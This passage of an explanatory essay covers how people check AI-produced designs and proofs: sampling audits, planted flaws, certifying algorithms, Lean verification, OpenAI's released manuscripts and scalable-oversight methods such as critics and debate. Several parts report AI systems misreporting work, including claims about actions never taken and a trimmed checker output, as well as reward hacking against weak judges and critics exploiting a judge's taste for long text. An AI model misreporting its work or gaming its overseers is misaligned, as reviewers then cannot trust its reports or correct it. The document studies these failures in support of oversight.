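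3. People roll dice to produce a starting number. A published program turns it into a list of random ballots, so anyone can repeat the calculation.
4. Auditors find those ballots, read them by hand and compare them with the machine's readings.
5. They stop if they have checked enough ballots with few enough errors. Otherwise they draw more, and may end up counting every ballot by hand.

The risk limit is the largest chance that the auditors will stop before a full hand count when the announced winner really lost. For a limit of 10%, they can stop once the number of ballots checked reaches

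(4.8 + 1.4 × o) / m

Here m is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast, and o is the number of checked ballots on which the machine overstated that lead by one vote. (The full formula also covers larger errors and errors in the loser's favour.)

If the winner has 4,000 votes out of 10,000 and the runner-up has 3,500, the margin m is 5% of the ballots, and the auditors can stop after checking 96 ballots if they find no errors. One error raises the number to 124. The sample can be this small because it takes many errors to change the result. If the winner really tied or lost because the machine gave them the runner-up's votes, it must have misread at least 250 ballots, and 96 random ballots have a 91% chance of including at least one of those.

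The number of ballots auditors need to check depends far more on the size of the lead than on the size of the electorate. In Merced County, California, auditors confirmed two results in 2011 by checking 198 of 7,120 ballots. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a related method could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California with about 97 of 13.7 million ballots. The US National Academy of Sciences and the American Statistical Association have recommended risk-limiting audits, according to *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020).

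A design that a single flaw can ruin has the same narrow margin as an election won by one vote. If the design has a million parts, m is one in a million and the formula gives 4.8 million checks, so checking every part would be quicker.

### Assumptions that machine-made designs break

Ballots and bullets stay the same while people check them, but the process that generates designs can change. *7 CFR Part 43*, a set of US federal rules on sampling, defines a lot as units of one size, type and style made under essentially the same conditions. A company that switches to a new AI model changes those conditions, so a clean sample of the old model's designs may not apply to the new model's.

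The engineer also needs a fresh sample after repairs, because the parts she has already checked no longer represent the batch. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 parts are flawed and a sample of 300 turns up three of them. If the machine repairs those three, every sampled part will pass, but 997 flawed parts will remain. She also has to count earlier failed attempts, because a batch with 1% flaws has a 5% chance of passing 299 checks, and a producer who submits it 14 times without changing it has about an even chance of getting it through. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes tests that stay statistically valid even if the auditor chooses what to check as she goes and stops when she likes, though a weak auditor may still fail to find the faults.

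Lindeman and Stark assume that each ballot has one correct reading, under rules that officials set before the audit. Reviewers, however, may reasonably disagree about whether code is too hard to maintain. They may also agree that every sampled part meets a specification that is itself wrong.

Flaws in machine-made designs often come in groups, because one program may repeat a mistake. The sample-size calculation still holds if the engineer picks every part at random from the whole batch, and the grouping can help her, since finding one flaw may lead her to the others. But the calculation does not hold if she picks parts that are close together, so reading 299 consecutive lines of code is not equivalent to checking 299 lines picked at random. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as all the ballots from 100 random precincts.

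An engineer who samples parts one at a time may also miss problems caused by how the parts interact, such as a rib that is too close to a hole.

### Where to look

A reviewer often knows that some work is riskier than the rest. Suppose a machine has made 10,000 changes to a program, of which 9,000 are routine and 1,000 alter how a database stores its records. Nine of the routine changes and 20 of the database changes have a serious flaw. The reviewer has time to check 300 changes and recognises every flaw she sees.

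| Method | Routine changes checked | Database changes checked | Flaws found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from all changes | about 270 | about 30 | 0.9 |
| Stratified, half from each group | 150 | 150 | 3.2 |
| Risk-directed, database only | 0 | 300 | 6 |

Risk-directed sampling finds the most flaws here because the reviewer is right about where they are. But she learns nothing about the routine changes and can't work out the overall flaw rate. If she finds three flaws one month and six the next, the machine may have got worse or she may have got better at guessing. A stratified sample lets her estimate the flaw rate in each group, then weight those rates by group size to estimate the overall rate.

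Bodkin and colleagues recommend that audits of whether people understand the work they approve be chosen partly at random, to track trends, and partly because of warning signs. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so warning signs become more important.

Dividing a sample among many groups leaves few checks for each. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), three people independently checked 30 random items from each of 12 groups of AI test material, without seeing the AI reviewers' verdicts. Even if all 30 items in a group are sound, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 9.5% of the group's items are flawed.

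### Checking a work report against the record

A reviewer can also number the statements in a work report, draw some at random and look for evidence of each in the execution record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted 20,641 claims from coding agents' reports and found that 63% described actions, such as editing a file, 32% described outcomes, such as a bug being fixed, and 5% described things the agent had not done. Readers most need to check the claims about outcomes, but these are the hardest to confirm from a log of actions.

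The reviewer should therefore ask what each piece of evidence establishes. Yang and colleagues found that the gap usually lies between something the agent really did and the broader result it claimed. In one case, an agent cut a code checker's output down to a line reporting 236 files checked in 144 milliseconds. That line is evidence that the checker ran, but not that the files were free of errors.

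A few checks can expose an unreliable agent even if they can't show that an individual report is correct. If each report makes five claims and one is false, checking one random claim in a report has a 20% chance of finding the false one. Checking one random claim in each of 14 reports has a 96% chance of finding at least one false claim.

Sampling the report can't reveal what it leaves out, so the reviewer has to sample the record as well. The imaginary report on 10,000 brackets left out the fact that ten of the 50 full simulations had crashed. An engineer who opened ten of the 50 simulation files at random would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one crash.

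### Looking through the discard pile

Lawyers can estimate false rejects with an elusion test. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant emails from an enormous collection, and software or keyword searches discard most of the rest. Someone then reads a random sample of the discarded documents and counts the relevant ones, according to ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence.

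In a US dispute over the patent for a cooling fan worn around the neck, according to FindLaw, one company's discard pile held 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 turned up two more that it should have handed over. That suggests about 490 in the whole pile (2 / 2,397 × 590,706). The estimate is very rough because it is based on only two finds, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60 to 1,800.

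An engineer could do the same with rejected designs, using a more accurate simulation than the search did. Suppose the search keeps 100 designs and discards a million, and she tests 3,000 of the discarded designs and finds that three are sound. That rate of 0.1% implies about 1,000 sound designs among the million discarded, ten times as many as the search kept. She could then sample more heavily from the near misses, or from the designs rejected for each recorded reason, to find out whether a particular rule is wrong. She should also sample the accepted designs. ACEDS warns that checking only the discard pile can overestimate how much of the relevant material a search found.

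Small samples are common. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of research on people working with AI, had a second AI re-check 30 random papers at each step. The second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions to keep or discard a paper. With only 30 papers, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Two AI systems may also agree because they make the same mistakes, and *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) suggests having a different model or a person repeat a sample of such checks.

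### Planting known flaws

All these estimates depend on how many flaws the reviewers notice. A manager can measure this by secretly adding known flaws to the work and counting how many the reviewers find.

If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws, they catch an estimated 60% of flaws. If they also find 30 real flaws, the work contained about 50 (30 / 0.6), and about 20 remain. The engineer who needed 299 clean checks with perfect reviewers would need 498 with these. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 20 planted flaws. The true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would leave between seven and 53 real flaws undetected.

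The calculation is also reliable only if the planted flaws are as hard to notice as the real ones. People can plant only flaws they can think of, and a machine may make mistakes that nobody would think to plant. Planting many flaws can make reviewers more alert than usual, since people are less likely to miss things they see often. The manager should plant only a few at a time and keep a list of them so that someone can remove them all before the design goes into use.

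Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal in which a company tells an AI to sabotage its research and tests whether the usual oversight would catch the sabotage.

### When the producer knows about the checks

A producer who knows which items people will check can take care over those and neglect the rest. Random selection prevents this only if the producer can't predict or influence it. In Merced County, for example, each of the four people present supplied two digits of the starting number for the random selection.

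An AI agent may be a poor choice to draw the sample. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to choose about 1% of customer requests at random and send them to a person. GPT-6 Sol picked nine of 1,008, which is about 1%, but it chose them by their identification codes. In a second batch it picked 17 of the 18 requests with the lowest codes and none of the other 990. A sender who knew this and could choose the code could avoid review. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked no requests in the first batch. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it almost every time, so it is safest to have trusted software draw the numbers.

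Penalties can make even a small sample effective. Suppose a contractor gains G by skipping a test and loses L if someone finds out. If reviewers check a fraction π of the work and catch a fraction d of the faults they look at, skipping the test doesn't pay when

π × d × L > G

If reviewers check 5% of the work and catch 60% of the faults in it, a contractor who skips a test to save $500 has a 3% chance of being caught. A penalty above about $16,700 would then outweigh the saving on average. A contractor who skips the test on 100 jobs has a 95% chance of being caught at least once, and may lose the customer for good.

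Harold Dodge, who helped develop acceptance sampling, wrote in 1942 that inspectors should check important features more strictly and go easier on producers whose quality is good. Producers then have a reason to improve before the inspector arrives. Bodkin and colleagues also propose penalties that escalate from pausing a release to suspending a team's permission to release anything.

An AI model has no money to lose, but its developers can train it on the results of the checks. This may mainly teach it to avoid the faults that reviewers notice, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained models on people's approval. A penalty on the company that uses the model makes more sense, because the company can decide to pay for better tests. But the penalty won't help with a flaw that the company doesn't know about and can't afford to find.

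## Can a design carry evidence that a simple program can check?

Sometimes one short piece of evidence can replace every rejection reason. Suppose a workshop has seven technicians, A to G, and seven machines, 1 to 7. A, B and C can run any machine, but D, E, F and G can run only machines 1 and 2. The manager wants as many machines as possible running at once, with a different technician on each. A program puts A on machine 3, B on 4, C on 5, D on 1 and E on 2, and reports that no assignment can run more than five machines.

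The program can prove to the manager that there is no permitted way to put six of the technicians on six of the machines by giving her a list of five names: A, B, C, machine 1 and machine 2. Every permitted pair of technician and machine includes at least one of these names. No technician or machine can be in two pairs at once, so six pairs would need six different names from the list, which has only five. To check the list, the manager confirms that each of the 29 permitted pairs includes a name on it. She doesn't have to ask why the program rejected each of the 35,280 ways to put six technicians on six machines.

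Mathematicians call the technicians and machines vertices, the permitted pairs edges, and a set of pairs with no vertex in common a matching. Dénes Kőnig proved in 1931 that a list like this always exists when each pair joins members of two separate groups, but it may not exist when people pair up within one group. Three friends can form only one pair at a time, but the list must name two of them to include someone from every possible pair. The certificate must then also use the fact that an odd group of 2k + 1 people can form at most k pairs at a time.

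### Bounds and certifying algorithms

A bound can do the same job for designs that people compare by cost or weight. Suppose a workshop makes x large brackets and y small ones. A large bracket takes 2 kg of metal and an hour's work and earns $30. A small one takes 1 kg and an hour and earns $20. The workshop has 100 kg of metal and 80 hours:

2x + y ≤ 100

x + y ≤ 80

A program recommends 20 large brackets and 60 small ones, which earn $1,800. Its certificate is the instruction "multiply both limits by 10 and add them", which gives

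30x + 20y ≤ 1,800

The left side is the workshop's earnings, so no plan can earn more than $1,800. If the program had found only a plan worth $1,750, the same bound would show that no other plan could beat it by more than $50.

Tight bounds like this one always exist for problems with simple proportional limits, if fractions of a bracket are allowed. With yes-or-no choices, a bound with a short proof may be far from the best design, and a tight bound may need an enormous proof. In an extreme case from 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek tried to split the whole numbers from 1 upwards into two groups so that neither contained three numbers with a² + b² = c². They found a split for the numbers up to 7,824, which a computer can check in moments. They also proved that no split exists for the numbers up to 7,825. That proof took up about 200 terabytes, so a program can check it but nobody can read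 it.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011), in *Certifying Algorithms*, recommend that programs produce a certificate with every answer. The idea grew partly out of a bug in a program Mehlhorn's group had written to decide whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. A user sent them a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. Later versions justified each "yes" with a drawing and each "no" by identifying a part of the network that cannot be drawn without a crossing.

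A small checker then confirms the certificate, so users can rely on the answer even if the main program is full of bugs. The certificate covers only that answer and depends on the input being right. If technician F learned to run machine 6 last week and nobody updated the list, the manager's certificate will pass the check, but she will still have an idle machine.

### How a proof assistant works

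Mathematicians can get certificates for much more general claims with a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the one that AI companies mostly use. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* gives a small example, adapted from a school competition. The formal statement is

if x < 2 and |x − 2| = p, then x − p = 2 − 2p

where x and p are real numbers. A language model found the proof. Since x is less than 2, |x − 2| equals −(x − 2), so p is 2 − x, and both sides of the conclusion come to 2x − 2. The model had to think of the first step, and a built-in routine handled the arithmetic.

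Lean's routines can be long and complicated, but each has to pass its result to the kernel, a much smaller program that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. A bug in a routine may make a proof fail, but it can't make a sound kernel accept an invalid one. The reader also has to confirm that the proof doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap, or add assumptions. She then needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses.

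Checking a proof by program saves an enormous amount of reading. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A swarm of AI agents had written it in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic's researchers said they could do the same job in 30 hours. At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, an inspection team would need 43 working years to read the original proof. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

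Formal proofs can also settle doubts about human work. Harald Helfgott claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, but his first proof had problems and the repaired version ran to more than 500 pages. In November 2026 a computer check confirmed the proof. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

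### Programs that arrive with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to software in 1996. An operating system sometimes has to run a stranger's code, such as a filter that picks out certain network messages, and a mistake in that code can crash the whole computer. Their method, proof-carrying code, has four steps:

1. The operating system publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a filter may use.
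2. The producer sends a filter together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The operating system works out from the filter's code what the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker confirms the proof, and only then does the filter run.

In their experiments, the check took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed with no further safety checks. The user doesn't need to trust the producer. If someone tampers with the filter on the way, it will fail the check unless the proof still shows that it is safe. However, the proof covers only the policy, so a filter can use memory correctly and still throw away messages that its user wanted.

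Producing the proof used to be the main obstacle. In 2009, Klein and colleagues reported spending about 20 person-years, including work on their tools, proving that the 8,700-line operating-system kernel seL4 meets its specification. If AI agents can write comparable proofs in days, buyers can reasonably demand them in many more cases.

### Proofs that need only a few random looks

Checking a few random lines of an ordinary proof will probably miss a single false one. In the early 1990s computer scientists worked out how to rewrite a proof so that a mistake affects nearly all of it. They called the result a probabilistically checkable proof.

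The method relies on polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 1. Two different polynomials with no power higher than x⁹⁹ can have the same value at no more than 99 points. Suppose a proof consists of 100 numbers. The producer uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial and writes out its values at 10,000 points. If she changes any of the 100 numbers, at least 9,901 of the 10,000 values change, so checking one value at random has a 99% chance of finding a difference.

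The checker has no correct copy to compare with, so the full method also tests that the values come from a polynomial and that the steps encoded in it follow from one another. A correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, any proof the producer writes will fail at least half the time. The checker reads the same small number of symbols however long the proof is. After 20 separate rounds, the chance of accepting a false claim is below one in a million (1/2²⁰).

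This method requires more work from the producer. She first needs a complete formal proof, and rewriting it makes it 100 times longer in the example, though the best methods add much less. She also has to commit to the text before the checker chooses where to look, so that she can't adapt her answers to the checker's choices. The method is most useful for confirming that someone else's computer did a long calculation correctly. It adds little for an engineer who can run Lean's kernel on the whole proof herself.

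### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased AI model wrote most of the text. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results and warned that some of the results without them could contain errors.

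Reports differ on how many of the results Lean had checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives about 42% of the main results, citing OpenAI's repository. Quanta Magazine says about a third had formal proofs. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The figures may differ partly because some count main results and others count manuscripts. OpenAI has said it will keep adding formal proofs.

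The first errors came to light within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three. None of them had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

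The Lean proofs matter more because the model failed on most of the 4,000 problems. Suppose it solved 300 of them and wrote a wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. If reviewers accepted all the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones, 74 of the 374 published results, or about a fifth, would be wrong. A sound proof checker would accept none of the wrong proofs. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model couldn't solve. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean verification contain errors, possibly serious ones.

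Mathematicians outside OpenAI have found it hard to check the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Of the seven he thought relevant, only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician's senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The summaries alone take up about 40 pages.

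Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the 372 families for useful new ideas and left their validity for later study. So by late November, outside experts had publicly confirmed several errors, but most of the results without formal proofs had still not been checked. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how experts also confirmed a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on major problems, though the main conclusions survived.

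Outsiders can't start checking another of OpenAI's claims. In late October the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

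Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one, because small slips can change its meaning. If someone added the condition p < 0 to the competition problem, no numbers would satisfy all the conditions, because |x − 2| is never negative. Lean would then accept a proof of any conclusion, including 1 = 2. Lean's conventions can also surprise people. For example, it defines 2 − 3 as 0 when working with whole numbers from zero upwards.

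These mistakes are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a widely used collection of 488 competition problems, each written in both English and Lean, and found that the two versions differed in more than half of them. That count includes simplifications as well as errors. For example, the original version of the problem about x and p requires students to find x − p, while the Lean version states the answer and requires only a proof.

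AI systems then had to translate each problem into Lean and prove it, and got credit only if the proof matched the English question. The best combination succeeded on about 36% of the problems. Earlier work had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which would suggest about 67% for both together. *ReForm* (2025), a paper on automatic translation into Lean, reports that even human experts made errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of cases.

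AI systems have improved since then, so the 2025 rates are not a reliable guide to newer ones. In May 2026 Meta released formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks that contained many errors, according to Quanta Magazine, but experts were satisfied with Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem and with Axiom's. Some statements are much easier to check than others. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a statement about finite simple groups depends on a long chain of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning.

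A formal proof can also be correct when the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of it, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, not 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

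They found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives. The matching estimate in the Lean code uses five, which makes it weaker. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative estimate in her own work has no formal evidence for it.

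### Is the checker sound?

People also have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to inspect. Fagan's team could go through a 6,000-line kernel in 40 hours. Even so, Sozeau and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Coq Coq Correct!* that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, an older proof assistant.

A bug like that rarely misleads a mathematician writing an honest proof. It is more dangerous when a machine tries millions of proofs and keeps whichever one passes, because that proof may pass only because of the bug. The best defence is to run the same proof through several kernels written by different people. According to Lean's website, a public system for comparing independent proof checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena, started in 2026.

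### Can proofs make AI safe in the physical world?

An engineer needs measurements to support the claim that the telescope's parachute will open with a shock of only 10 g. This is a claim about the world, and the engineer can't show that it is true from the formula for the aluminium strip's strength.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) think proofs could still help to make powerful AI safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they propose three components:

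- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million per year, and the world model can include what its builders are unsure about. Proponents argue that tests can't cover every situation a very capable AI will meet, and that AI could do much of the work of writing models and proofs. People would then have to check the model and the specification, but not every plan the AI produces.

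Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) sets out the main objections. A proof is about symbols, so its guarantee about the world can only be as good as the model of the world it uses. For many of the worst dangers, nobody has a model that is detailed enough. An engineered disease, for example, would require a detailed model of the human body, and nobody could measure all the starting conditions that model would need. A proof about a machine also stops applying when a part wears out or someone modifies the machine, so people would have to keep inspecting it. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon.

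Programmers could plausibly prove that the software in a DNA synthesis machine will never let it make a sequence that isn't on an approved list, because that is a claim about a program. Proving that the machine will never make a dangerous sequence would require a way to calculate what any piece of DNA does inside a living body. The first proof is useful, but biologists still have to decide what goes on the list, and the machine will refuse many harmless sequences that nobody has reviewed.

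Social systems are harder still. To guarantee that reorganising a country's food supply will leave nobody hungry, a planner would need a model of how farmers, shops and governments will react, including those who try to profit from the plan's rules. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the world for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a safer mode if it is. This helps if the signs appear early and the safer mode is still available, which is more likely for a power station than for a national economy.

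Even in software, when a proof fails to guarantee correct behavior, the reason is usually that one of its assumptions is false. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems whose designers had proved that they had important properties. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were at the boundary between the verified code and what surrounded it, such as the operating system.

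### What a passing test adds

Most designs come with test results instead of a proof. Even for the tested cases, a pass is evidence of quality only if the tests measure what people want.

OpenAI found in February 2026 that many tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that companies had used to compare AI models, were faulty. It audited 138 problems that models often failed and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the full set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions, for instance because a function had a different name. In 18.8%, the tests demanded features that the problem description didn't mention. Because the audit concentrated on problems that models failed, it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions, but would have missed many that accept wrong ones.

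Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the developers' own tests on solutions that had passed the benchmark. About 7.8% failed. The benchmark had missed these failures because it ran only some of the test files.

Better tests reduce both kinds of error, and for many programs they are the best evidence available. Sumner's tests missed 19 regressions in Bun. A proof that the new version behaved exactly like the old one would have ruled them out, but someone would first have had to formally specify how more than half a million lines of code should behave, and then check that specification.

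## Can other AI systems do the reading for us?

Most designs come without a formal proof, and their tests can miss things, so someone still has to look for flaws. Another AI system could read in minutes what would take a person years, but people would then have to decide whether to believe its findings, which may be no easier than judging the design. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to judge unaided.

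### A critic that points out flaws

A fault is usually easier to confirm than to find, and an AI critic takes advantage of this:

1. One model produces a design.
2. A second model looks for flaws and writes a critique.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, checks whether the reported flaws are real.
4. The judge accepts the design or sends it back.

A critic reviewing the imaginary report on 10,000 brackets might write that nobody simulated the sideways shock on design 7,212. The engineer could confirm this by opening one folder. If the critic reports nothing, she learns much less, because either the design is sound or the critic missed a problem.

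In 2022 Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and OpenAI's CriticGPT did the same for computer code in 2024. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that such critics also invent problems. They also cite Saunders and colleagues' finding that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. Critics may therefore improve only as fast as the models whose designs they check.

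Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. Sometimes the judge read only the stronger model's defence of its answer, and sometimes it also read a critique.

In three of the five pairs, the critique raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points out of 100. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, 73 to 100 fewer for every 1,000. It rejected about as many right answers as before. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique is more efficient.

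The other two pairs showed no clear benefit. Their critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, and the judges tended to repeat the critics' opinions instead of checking them. But the three successful pairs were also the most capable, and with only five pairs it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Before relying on a critic, an engineer could test both explanations by giving it designs whose flaws she already knows and seeing whether it finds more than she does.

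### Training a designer against a critic

Wen and colleagues found that training on people's approval can make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this when the judge is a weaker AI. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

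Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its score kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain of about two percentage points is small, but Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

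The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long text. A 150-word limit stopped this, although some flaws take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think a model trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless its developers impose such limits.

### Splitting a task into parts a person can judge

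A person who can't judge a whole task may still be able to judge its parts. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe the general procedure:

1. Split the task into simpler tasks whose answers would help with the original one.
2. Split those in the same way, until each is simple enough for a person to do or judge.
3. Use the answers to the simplest tasks to do the ones above them, and continue up to the original task.

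One of their examples is a report on how to limit climate change. Writing it involves listing the most promising measures, and part of that is finding out how much reducing food waste helps.

An engineer could split the question "Does this bracket meet the specification?" into one question for each of the six requirements, then split the one about shocks into questions about the load, the mesh and the version of the design. AI systems could answer most of these, and she could check any answer herself.

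The number of small questions grows quickly. If the engineer splits every task into ten, three times over, she has 1,000 questions. At five minutes each, they would take her 83 hours, so she would have to rely on AI for most of them and check a sample.

Splitting the task can also hide a problem that involves two parts of the design, such as a rib that is too close to a hole. It doesn't reveal missing requirements either, such as the manufacturing requirement that NASA's expert designers never received. Wu and colleagues say it is still an open question how many real tasks people can split this way.

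### Summaries of summaries

Wu and colleagues used the method to summarise whole novels with GPT-3, an early language model:

1. A program cuts the book into short sections.
2. The model summarises each section.
3. The program joins about ten neighbouring summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. They repeat this until one summary covers the whole book.

A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense alone, so the model also received summaries of what came before. People rated the summaries during training. Someone rating a higher-level summary had to read only the summaries below it, not the book. Collecting examples from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

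About 5% of the books got a summary as good as one written by a person. The other summaries usually included important events but often left out important details. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the model's best summary covered his health care law and the raid on Osama bin Laden, but not his marriage or his election to the Senate. A version of the model with less training also left those out, but mentioned a woman named Laura who had breast cancer.

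Newer models summarise much better than GPT-3, but losses still add up over several rounds. The million rejection reasons in the earlier example contain 100 million words. If every round shortens the text to a tenth, four rounds leave 10,000 words, which an engineer can read in 42 minutes. Suppose that a fact she needs has a 90% chance of surviving each round. Its chance of reaching her is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

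so she never sees about a third of such facts. For 95% of them to reach her, each round would have to keep 98.7%. If a fact looks unimportant and has only a 50% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving all four is 6%.

The calculation assumes that a fact has the same chance of being kept in every round. In practice, the model will probably keep a fact it has already kept twice, so more of the losses may happen in the first round.

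Wu and colleagues note that a reader can trace a statement in the final summary back through the lower levels to the original text. This is a good way to catch invented facts. To find omitted facts, the engineer would have to pick important facts from random sections of the original and check whether they reached the final summary. If a third of the important facts are missing, a sample of eight has a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

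She could also tell the model to always pass on certain facts, such as every crashed simulation. The same precaution would make sense when summarizing an agent's execution record or a company's records of how people use its AI. But it only protects the kinds of facts that someone thought to list.

### Two systems argue before a judge

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who doesn't need to see most of the material, decides which system said the most true and useful things. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

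Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only that last point. The systems never list every consideration about Alaska and Bali, because each uses only the argument most likely to win.

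The method depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They think experiments should settle whether this is true.

If the claim holds, debate can deal with some questions that have no quick certificate. A delivery firm can't easily confirm that a route through 60 towns is the shortest. But if Alice proposes a route and Bob wins by finding a shorter one, the firm only has to add up the distances for two routes. In symbols, Alice's route x is right if

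for every route y that Bob could name, length(x) ≤ length(y)

If Bob is good at finding routes and can't beat hers, that is evidence that hers is the shortest. It isn't proof, because a stronger opponent might find a better one.

Debate can also check a claim about a huge number of designs. Irving and colleagues show how to do this for a count of prime numbers, and the same steps work for a search through possible designs. Suppose Alice claims that exactly 312 of the 1,048,576 designs allowed by 20 yes-or-no choices meet the specification, and Bob disagrees.

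1. Alice divides her total between the two halves of the list, for example 200 and 112.
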